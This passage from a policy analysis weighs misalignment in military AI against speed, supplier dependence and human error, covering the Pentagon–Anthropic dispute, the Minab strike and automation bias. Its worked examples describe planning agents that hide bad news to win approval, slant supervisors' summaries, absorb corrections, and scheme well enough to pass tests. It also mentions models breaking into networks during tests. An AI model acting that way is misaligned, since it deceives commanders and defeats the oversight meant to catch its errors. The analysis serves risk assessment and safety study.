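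More capable models usually make fewer ordinary errors. A model that can handle longer files, for example, is less likely to drop the engineers' report. Capability is less likely to prevent failures that come from a wrong aim. In the earlier example, reviewers approve 80 percent of plans with no bad news and 60 percent of plans with some, so hiding a problem improves the chance of approval only if they catch fewer than a quarter of omissions. They might catch 40 percent of a weaker model's omissions, in which case it would get 48 percent approval by hiding problems and 60 percent by disclosing them. They might catch only 10 percent of a more skillful model's omissions, and hiding problems would then raise its approval rate to 72 percent. The same reviewers, using the same rule, would therefore train the weaker model to disclose problems and the stronger one to hide them.

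Greater capability also helps against misalignment, because a better model understands more of what its commander wants and a ministry can use it to check other models' work. Misalignment therefore does not necessarily get worse with every new model. The safer conclusion is that a buyer can learn almost nothing about misalignment from a rising score on military tasks.

**Copies of a model fail independently.** As the division's case showed, a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first if both learned the same habit. This is the weakest of the five as an argument for something new, because reliability engineers have studied common-cause failure for decades. In one simple method, they estimate the fraction *β* of a component's failures that would hit its backup too. If each component fails with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about

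*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 5 percent and full independence, the chance that the system and its backup both fail is 0.25 percent, as before. If half the failures have a common cause, it rises to about 2.6 percent, and if all of them do, it is 5 percent and the backup is useless. For the engineer, misalignment is mostly a reason to use a high *β*. It is also a reason to look for shared causes in unfamiliar places, since models from two different companies could have learned the same habit from similar reviewers.

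Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes a further way for agents to fail together. One agent behaves oddly, and the agents working with it react defensively and become harder to correct. That makes them look odd too, and the process continues until the commander has lost control of the whole group. Sahoo compares this with traditional automation and finds no analogue. That seems too strong, because power grids have collapsed in much the same way, with each protective switch working as designed.

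Treating misalignment as another kind of unreliability assumes that a system does not affect its own supervision. That is true of a failing brake, which has no influence over the mechanic who inspects it, but a planning agent writes the summary its supervisor uses to judge the plan. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such software can "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

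Even the pessimistic fault tree can underestimate the risk, because it assumes the worst about the software but can still be wrong about how often people miss the software's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer assumes the agent will certainly choose the bad bridge, and that the movement officer and the convoy commander each miss such a mistake 10 percent of the time. If they check independently, the truck reaches the bridge with probability 1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But if both read the agent's summary and the summary leaves the bridge out, each might miss the mistake 90 percent of the time, and the probability is 81 percent.

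Corrections can also fail when an agent formally accepts an order and then replans so that little changes, which Sahoo calls "correction absorption." Sahoo proposes measuring this by dividing the change in behavior that follows a correction by the change the operator intended. In a hypothetical surveillance mission, a commander tells a drone to ignore a false target, and the drone moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere, which gives a ratio of 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.6 for a moderate correction and 0.9 for a large one. The drone resists because of an enemy's fake sensor data, so this isn't a pure case of misalignment, but the measurement would also work if the drone had learned to resist in training. An officer who believes the agent has obeyed has no reason to switch it off, so the measurement would reveal failures that an off switch alone would not prevent.

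### Who wants a separate category

Several people with defense or intelligence backgrounds have asked for misalignment to have its own risk category. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to develop controls for the "explainability, alignment, and control problems inherent in all AI systems" before deploying any such system. The paper also called predicting an AI system's behavior from experience with human beings a fallacy, which challenges officers who expect to supervise an agent as they would a junior colleague.

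The best-known list is probably RAND's. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd wrote a paper in February 2025 on five hard national security problems that artificial general intelligence would create, and the next month Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a Senate subcommittee:

- "Wonder weapons" might give whoever first built them a decisive advantage.
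- Systemic shifts might change the balance of power between states.
- Nonexperts might get help in making dangerous weapons.
- "Artificial entities" might act with enough autonomy to count as independent actors in the world.
- The race to build such AI might itself cause instability.

Misalignment is a property of the AI systems themselves. Mitre describes loss of control as its extreme case, in which a machine resists being turned off, and wants the government to have plans ready for such an event.

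RAND's list separates misalignment from both enemies and malfunctions, as advocates of a separate category want. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in its discussions of advanced AI made a similar distinction, naming systems that pursue misaligned objectives alongside weapons proliferation and destabilizing military uses. But Mitre's example is an AI that "breaks out of the box" and roams cyberspace. A planner could easily treat that as one more foreign actor to track, and it is very different from an agent that stays where the division put it and writes slightly dishonest plans.

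Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, discuss systems closer to what troops might soon receive. They propose five criteria that every military AI system should meet before fielding: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Justified confidence means evidence that the system performs its function reliably, so they treat alignment as separate from reliability. For instance, a loitering munition might be very good at finding and hitting targets but still "creatively" look for them in a no-strike zone.

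The proposal covers only narrow AI, and its alignment criterion is less distinct from reliability than it seems. It concedes that nobody can measure alignment completely, and suggests that a system might pass if extensive testing shows no violation of set constraints. A defender of the existing categories could fairly call this a reliability test with a different list of failures, and a scheming model could also pass it.

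Pistillo and Stix take a position between the two sides, and it may be the most practical one. They would keep the Pentagon's terms, reliability and governability, but change what testers do under them. A reliable system, according to a Pentagon testing guidebook they cite, consistently does its intended job and avoids unwanted behavior. They argue that no existing test can show that a model tends to behave as intended. Testers can only look for signs that it doesn't, much as investigators do in a background check, and scheming is one of the worst signs. For governability, they would add tests of whether the surrounding safeguards would hold if a misaligned model had already slipped through.

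Official policy has also moved some way toward separating the properties. Memorandum 11 defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability separately, which would be odd if reliability already included the other three. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring AI that is "steerable to the commander's intent, and controllable when it drifts". On that reading, a system can drift from the commander's intent without having broken down. The Department of Defense acknowledges on its system safety page that the discipline needs further development to deal with autonomy and AI.

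### Whether the label changes a decision

Defenders of the existing categories can fairly reply that a new label adds nothing unless it changes a test or a decision. If an assessor writes "misalignment" instead of "operating incorrectly" but does the same analysis and installs the same barrier, the new term makes no practical difference. Most of the remedies for the bridge are the same under either name. Two of the five assumptions also add little to the case for a new category because, long before any headquarters was given a language model, engineers had stopped assuming that software fails randomly or that backups fail independently.

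The reply is less convincing about supervision and testing. An assessor thinking only of unreliability could reasonably count the movement officer and the convoy commander as two independent checks and give the adviser index 2. If she suspects that the agent may slant its summaries, she has to ask what each of them reads, and she might give it index 1 or insist that one of them get the engineers' reports directly. The misalignment label then changes her decision under the same standard, although a very careful engineer might have reached the same decision without it.

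The label also matters after a test catches the agent leaving out the bridge. Assessors normally correct the fault, run the test again, and close the case if the agent passes. This is sensible for a coding error. But if the fault was a learned disposition, the correction is more training, which might teach the agent to be candid about bridges in general or only when it seems to be under test. The agent would pass the second test in both cases, so an assessor who takes misalignment seriously would want other evidence before letting it plan another convoy.

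## The view that delay and dependence on suppliers are the greater dangers

If an assessor keeps a model out of service until she has better evidence about its dispositions, the division has to use an older model in the meantime. The Pentagon's current leaders think this delay is riskier than using the new model without that evidence. They also worry more about the companies that supply the models than about aims the models may have picked up by accident.

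### The January 2026 strategy

In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He judged that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

So Hegseth named "imperfect alignment" as a risk but ranked it below delay. His meaning is somewhat uncertain, because he didn't define the term, and elsewhere the strategy uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with one another. He could conceivably have meant fielding a system before every office had signed off on it, but the technical sense seems more likely in a document about AI models.

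Four of Hegseth's orders put the ranking into practice:

- **A 30-day target.** The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office must arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. This is a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.
- **A Barrier Removal Board.** It meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes test and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring.
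- **An "any lawful use" clause.** Every contract for AI services had to include it within 180 days, so that a supplier's usage policy could not rule out a lawful military use.
- **Benchmarks for model objectivity.** Hegseth wanted these within 90 days, to keep out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers.

The board matters most for misalignment because it could presumably waive parts of Directive 3000.09, including the duty to analyze emergent behavior in weapons. The directive is only a departmental rule, whereas Congress ordered the framework for assessing models by statute, in section 1533, so the board could not waive that framework.

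Hegseth also argued for learning through use. He wanted to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years", and improve the systems faster than an enemy could adapt. This is probably right for faults that users can see, since testers may learn less from a year in a laboratory than from a month in a working headquarters. But the method works only if somebody notices that the system has failed, and the division's staff blamed the bridge instead.

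The strategy's funding rule could make that worse, because it bases decisions about which AI systems to fund or retire mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". Staff officers may well prefer an agent whose plans get approved, so an agent that regularly leaves out bad news could be used more and keep its funding. Its measured mission impact would suffer only if someone traced the late ammunition back to its plan.

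### What the speed argument has to assume

Hegseth gave no figures, but the claim is a comparison of expected losses. Suppose a new model is ready, an older one is in service, and the ministry can either field the new one now or test it for two more months. Let

- *q* be the chance of a conflict in those two months in which the newer model would matter,
- *D* be the extra loss from fighting that conflict with the older model,
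- *p* be the chance that the new model has a serious misalignment,
- *r* be the chance that the extra testing finds it, and
- *M* be the loss if nobody finds it.

Waiting costs *qD* on average and prevents an average loss of *prM*. Fielding the model now is better when

*qD* > *prM*

An adversary's pace mainly affects *D*. Fighting with an older model leads to heavy losses if the enemy gets equally good models to its troops within weeks, but only small losses if the enemy is a year behind. The table uses invented numbers in arbitrary units of loss.

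| Assumptions | Expected cost of waiting | Expected loss that waiting prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 10% × 50% × 10 = 0.5 | Field now |
| The model plans for many headquarters, so a hidden fault does four times the harm | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 10% × 50% × 40 = 2.0 | Wait |
| Starting case, but the adversary is far behind | 5% × 5 = 0.25 | 10% × 50% × 10 = 0.5 | Wait |
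| The model plans for many headquarters, but the extra tests rarely find the fault | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 10% × 10% × 40 = 0.4 | Field now |

The answer reverses easily when these assumptions change, and none of them is absurd. The strategy doesn't estimate any adversary's speed, the harm from a month's delay, or the likelihood of a misalignment failure. Hegseth mentions a classified annex, which might contain such estimates, but readers cannot check the ranking from the public version.

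The last row weakens one argument for more caution. If a model is scheming well enough to pass the extra tests, two more months of testing achieve very little, so pessimism about tests is a poor reason for delay. It is a better reason to limit what the model may do, which reduces *M* without withholding the model from everyone. For example, staff could use a new model for drafts on the first day but wait to use it for convoy planning. Hegseth's 30-day target doesn't distinguish between uses.

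The inequality also shows that it is a mistake to compare the two risks as wholes, as Hegseth did. Only the part of the misalignment risk that waiting would remove should count against speed, and the harm from delay is only the loss of the new model's advantage over the old one. Hegseth complained about models that are "months or years old". That advantage could be very large over years, but it is usually smaller over two months.

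Suppose the Pentagon fields a new model every month, and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious fault that quick testing misses. If the faults are independent, the chance of fielding at least one bad model during the year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent, though each bad model would be replaced within a month. If successive models inherit their faults from similar training, the chance is lower than 22 percent, but replacing a bad model doesn't get rid of the problem.

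### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon pressed for the "any lawful use" clause before Hegseth made it general policy. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout that time, the company's terms for military customers barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

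Anthropic's reasons were partly moral and partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In a January email, he told the Pentagon that the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

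The Pentagon held that commanders answer to elected leaders and the law, and that a company should not have a veto over their operations. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later wrote, in a post quoted by MeriTalk, that the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", decide how the military operates.

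Two episodes made the worry more concrete. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander in combat can't count on somebody answering. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that this was the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

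Anthropic refused the clause on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do any business with it. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized banning contractors from doing business with Anthropic outside their military work. The company was formally designated a supply-chain risk on March 3. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

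### From a remote switch to the next version

Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also described the model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might hold "hidden biases or backdoors". The claim about remote interference did not hold up in court. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for use on Pentagon systems, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what users ask. The usage limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

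Government lawyers then made a more serious argument, about the next version of Claude. Engineers can't patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. They train a new one and replace the old one entirely, so Anthropic could, in the government's words, "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Lin objected that many software suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the Pentagon had no evidence Anthropic would. The Pentagon and cloud companies also test each new Claude model before it enters service, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss hidden biases.

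The fear of altered updates is hard to reconcile with the 30-day target. Every new model gives its supplier another chance to change something, and a short deadline leaves testers less time to find the change. A ministry that wants every new version immediately has to trust its suppliers a good deal, because if it seriously feared sabotage, it would want fewer versions or longer tests.

### Where the litigation stands

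The government used two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results on them. On August 27, Lin set aside the designation under an older statute, section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that openly insisting on contract terms did not pose that risk, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company due process. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

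On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader procurement law from 2018. That law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might well have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude so that it would not perform national security functions, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Katsas also answered the point that Anthropic has no remote switch, saying that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber".

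Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception, like the law's other verbs, which include "sabotage", and she thought Congress had not meant to reach a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely, based on three earlier cases. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

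The Pentagon has meanwhile widened its choice of suppliers. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September, 90 percent of the classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, Michael confirmed in Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). The move took more than six months, and the Pentagon lost a model its own secretary had praised. When speed conflicted with control over a supplier, the leadership chose control, though officials might reply that the replacements were just as good.

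### What "alignment" came to mean

Michael's objection went beyond the contract and evidently extended to contractors that use Claude in their own work. In March he told CNBC that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because it has a "different policy preference" built in, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He pointed to the constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have, and said troops might end up with ineffective weapons and body armor as a result.

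Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* (2026) presents the same values as a safety measure. The company attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe behavior to causes that include "overtly or subtly harmful values", and tries to train its models to have good ones. Michael saw that training as the hazard. Both sides therefore agreed that training can give a model values that affect its work in ways the user did not request. They disagreed about whose values those should be, and their argument largely left out tendencies that nobody chose.

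The court record does mention those tendencies. Lin noted among the undisputed facts that language models can give responses that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and that the risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little supervision. This account of misalignment is plainer than those in most defense policies, but it played almost no part in the decision because the case was about what Anthropic might do on purpose.

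| Concern | Who wants the behavior | What the division might see | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The supplier, openly | A contract that forbids some uses of a model that would otherwise perform them | An "any lawful use" clause |
| Values the supplier chose | The supplier, openly | An agent that refuses part of a task, or slants its advice | A different model; objectivity benchmarks |
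| Sabotaged update | The supplier, secretly | A new version that fails at particular tasks | Comparing each version with the last |
| Unintended aim | Nobody | A persuasive plan that omits the bridge | Finding and changing what training rewarded |

The best-documented case of a supplier's values interfering with government work is mild. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The agency could see the refusals, and Anthropic worked with it and other companies to fix the problem.

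An "any lawful use" clause does not remove a model's unintended aim, because it changes only what the customer may do with the model. Objectivity benchmarks could help more, since Hegseth asked for "objectively truthful responses" and a plan that fails to mention a weak bridge does not meet that standard. But he introduced the benchmarks with a complaint about diversity programs and "social ideology", so testers would naturally write questions about politics. To catch the division's agent, they would have to include questions whose true answers the officer asking would not want to hear.

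Michael has asked suppliers for a different kind of safety, which is protection against adversaries using their models. In June he said that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). According to the report of his September remarks, he also dismissed a widely shared warning from an Anthropic researcher. After a year like this, a Pentagon official who brings up alignment may seem to be taking a hostile company's side. This is a guess, but it would help explain why the subject is harder to raise now than Hegseth's own wording suggests.

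### Whether speed and more suppliers are enough

The obvious reply to Hegseth is that a misaligned model is itself a military disadvantage. The division's guns had no ammunition for the second day's strikes, which is the kind of harm people who fear delay want to prevent. An enemy gains as much from that shortage as from a slow American software program.

The objection that agents may hide problems in their plans is weaker than it looks for routine work. Suppose a staff needs 48 hours to write a plan by hand and 6 hours with an agent, and that one in ten of the agent's plans hides a problem that causes a day's delay. The average loss is 2.4 hours per plan, against a saving of 42. The objection becomes strong when a hidden problem could lose a battle, and an agent that conceals bad news does so where the news is worst. Speed is therefore a good argument for giving agents work where a bad plan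 is easy to correct, but a poor one for giving them everything within 30 days. An adversary that rushes its own models into service takes the same risk, so fielding a model second is not always a disadvantage.

Adding suppliers is a good remedy for dependence, because the Pentagon needs only one of them to keep providing its model in a crisis. If each of four companies has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing, and they decide independently, the chance that all four withdraw is 0.01 percent.

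A single misaligned model can do harm wherever it is used. If each of the four models has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious unintended aim, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one has it, though the Pentagon could at least use the sound models to check the others. If the companies' training is so similar that either all four models have the fault or none does, the chance is 10 percent, but if they do have it, there is no sound model to switch to or to use for checks. Neither figure is lower than the 10 percent risk from a single supplier, and competition among suppliers would lower the risk only if buyers could tell which models were sound.

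Government lawyers conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If they were right, the models that replaced Claude could also have the hidden biases that Michael warned about, and their suppliers might not know either.

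## The view that human error and ordinary malfunction matter more

Some journalists, safety engineers and human rights campaigners agree with Hegseth that misalignment isn't the main danger, but they want the military to slow down. They argue that the AI already in service makes ordinary mistakes, and that civilians die because hurried people act on them, while governments discuss whether a future system will act against its developers.

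### The distraction argument

In late September, Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that politicians and the press were preoccupied with whether rogue AI would end humanity, and that few were putting the question to the Pentagon. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Biddle compared this to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, which is alarming but doesn't mean the missile has bad intentions. Warnings of human extinction remained vague about how a language model would cause it, but Biddle could point to a case in which one had nearly caused a clash between nuclear powers.

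Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that tech executives grow rich while the public, told that AI will bring either apocalypse or redemption, overlooks the harms of data centers and of AI in war.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the engineering case for this view in Democracy Now!'s interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Khlaaf worked on safety in nuclear defense and aviation before joining OpenAI. Safety engineers in those fields ask whether a system is accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose. Khlaaf says AI companies have borrowed the word "safety" for questions about whether a system is autonomous or has intentions, which lets them blame the machine for their own decisions. In a statement on the Pentagon's negotiations with suppliers, Khlaaf argued that even the companies' "red lines" divert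 scrutiny from the real problem, which is that generative AI makes things up and is often about 50 percent accurate.

A single accuracy figure can't describe a general-purpose model, because error rates vary widely between tasks and newer models have improved on many of them. Khlaaf's claim that AI "only does what we tell it to do" is also too strong. She acknowledges in the same interview that developers may specify a task imprecisely, which is roughly what safety researchers mean by specification gaming. But her point about blame still holds, since people choose how to train a model and decide to field it.

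In a joint statement published by Amnesty International (2026), human rights groups go further and call on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the Dutch peace organization PAX, concludes that decision-support systems speed up those steps so much that meaningful human control becomes impossible. A halt would also protect against a misaligned targeting model, so the campaigners and people worried about misalignment want much the same thing here.

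### A false report about a Chinese ship

Biddle's example comes from CNN. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) write that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military immediately planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed troops were preparing to board, and the other two said that military planes were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

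An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyze a ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, but one source called the resulting report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Accounts of how the error was discovered give little detail and differ slightly. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, writes that officials discovered it shortly before the operation. The Jerusalem Post reports that a special operations analyst found that the report was AI-generated. Neither explains what led anyone to check, so it is unclear whether a routine check caught the error or the military was lucky. The story also still depends on CNN's sources, and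 in early October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified it.

Of the five sources of harm, ordinary model error best fits the incident. An operator who passed the answer on and others who acted on it made the error worse. Nothing suggests that an enemy or a supplier was involved.

A learned disposition is harder to rule out than it seems. Suppose training gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting it doesn't know. Guessing then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even when the guess has only a 5 percent chance of being right, so the model may learn to identify cargo confidently from a vague manifest. It might also learn to favor the answer the question suggests. A tester could check by giving the model a few hundred harmless manifests, half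 with a hint that the ship is suspicious, and comparing how often it reports weapons in each half. If the rates differed a lot, "ordinary error" would be an incomplete description, but ordinary error is still the better guess without such a test.

### AI in the Iran campaign

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The role of the language model Claude is less certain. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest.

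The worst known mistake of the campaign came on its first day, February 28. Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts run from 150 to more than 170. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from unnamed officials.

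According to Pentagon investigators, the errors that led to the strike on an Iranian primary school began years before the war. US intelligence had listed the site as a military facility, but satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a soccer field. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff then relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, gives these details, and Erfan traces the findings to a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it.

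An earlier report describes nearly the opposite failure. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in one program and staff were looking at another. If there were no warnings, the remedy is to add them, but if officials ignored them, the software should block a target until somebody has looked at a recent picture.

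EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports two more serious claims. Bloomberg said that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and a UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. The evidence for the main claims varies a good deal:

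| Claim | Who supports it | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maven helped select targets in the campaign | Senior officials | Established |
| A US strike hit the school | Unnamed US officials; a UN mission | Well supported, though Washington had not publicly accepted responsibility by September |
| Outdated intelligence led to the strike | Unnamed officials, in several news reports | Well supported, but no published finding |
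| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Officials involved in the Pentagon's review | Reported, but no published finding |
| Maven recommended the school site | Bloomberg, as EconoTimes reports | Allegation |
| A language model's error caused the strike | No named source or official finding | Not shown |

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the strike. Reviewers working from outdated files had no obvious reason to question the site's military label unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. The later finding about over-reliance is consistent with this account, because relying too much on a program is also a human mistake.

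Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A simple calculation supports their concern, since ten teams checking 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have about 14 minutes for each. But haste on the day can't fully explain Minab, because the military had had since 2019 to correct the file. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reasonably attributes the problem to the combination of outdated intelligence and systems built to turn it quickly into decisions.

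The Minab case, like the ship case, therefore fits the view that ordinary error and operators matter more. One detail is closer to misalignment. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken the pace of strikes for success. Here the people have the wrong goal, but if developers trained a model to maximize the number of targets, the model could learn the same goal and keep pursuing it after the leaders had changed their minds.

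### How people come to accept a wrong answer

Automation bias helps explain why a chatbot's reading of a manifest could set aircraft moving. Khlaaf thinks it makes the line between decision-support software and autonomous weapons superficial, because a person under pressure may approve whatever the software recommends. She cites a case in which a language model that the Israeli military used to help translate intercepted Arabic mistranslated "payment" as "payload", and people were put on a target list, though someone caught the error.

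Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgment, then received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency leveled off among people who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public in no danger, so the results may not carry over to trained officers in a war, but they suggest that a short introductory course could make staff trust a model more than they should.

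An older experiment, which also measured omissions, gives a better idea of how large the effect can be. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that usually told them when something needed attention. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The students with the aid had all the information they needed in front of them, as the division's staff would if the engineers' reports were open on the next screen.

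Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) ties this to the distraction argument, claiming that overstating what AI can do encourages its use in war and makes people unfamiliar with it more likely to accept wrong output. Horowitz and Kahn's study partly supports this, because the description of the adviser's competence affected people's choices. But the effect depends on the warning. An officer who hears that AI may soon outthink humanity might well trust a chatbot more, whereas a warning that this chatbot may leave out bad news should reduce that trust.

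### Whether one worry displaces the other

Concern about misalignment can hardly have led defense ministries to neglect human error and reliability, because their documents seldom mention misalignment. Most of the American documents name malfunctions or human error, and none has a separate category for a learned disposition.

The complaint is more plausible for public debate. Biddle lists a bill for an emergency "kill switch" and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt AI development among the responses to the summer's break-ins. A kill switch would not have helped with the ship, because the chatbot gave its answer before anyone saw a reason to turn it off. But Congress held its hearing on targeting during the same panic, and Gillibrand's bill covers malfunctions as well as deceptive models. These examples are anecdotal, and a proper test would compare something countable, such as testers'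 hours or hearings on each subject, before and after the alarm.

Displacement could also happen inside the Pentagon. The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* found that the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies state that the companies can help it understand the risks of coming models and avoid strategic surprise. Khlaaf doubts that companies whose models broke into other firms' networks are fit to advise on guardrails. The critics would have a good case if the Pentagon moved its few specialists from work on today's chatbots to forecasts about next year's.

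But the known obstacles to checking have other causes. Officials who discussed the Minab review cited staffing cuts, and Erfan says the office that protects civilians has been gutted. Hegseth's strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to fielding AI. When a ministry cuts the staff who check a model's work, both errors and misalignment become harder to catch.

### Whether the same checks are enough

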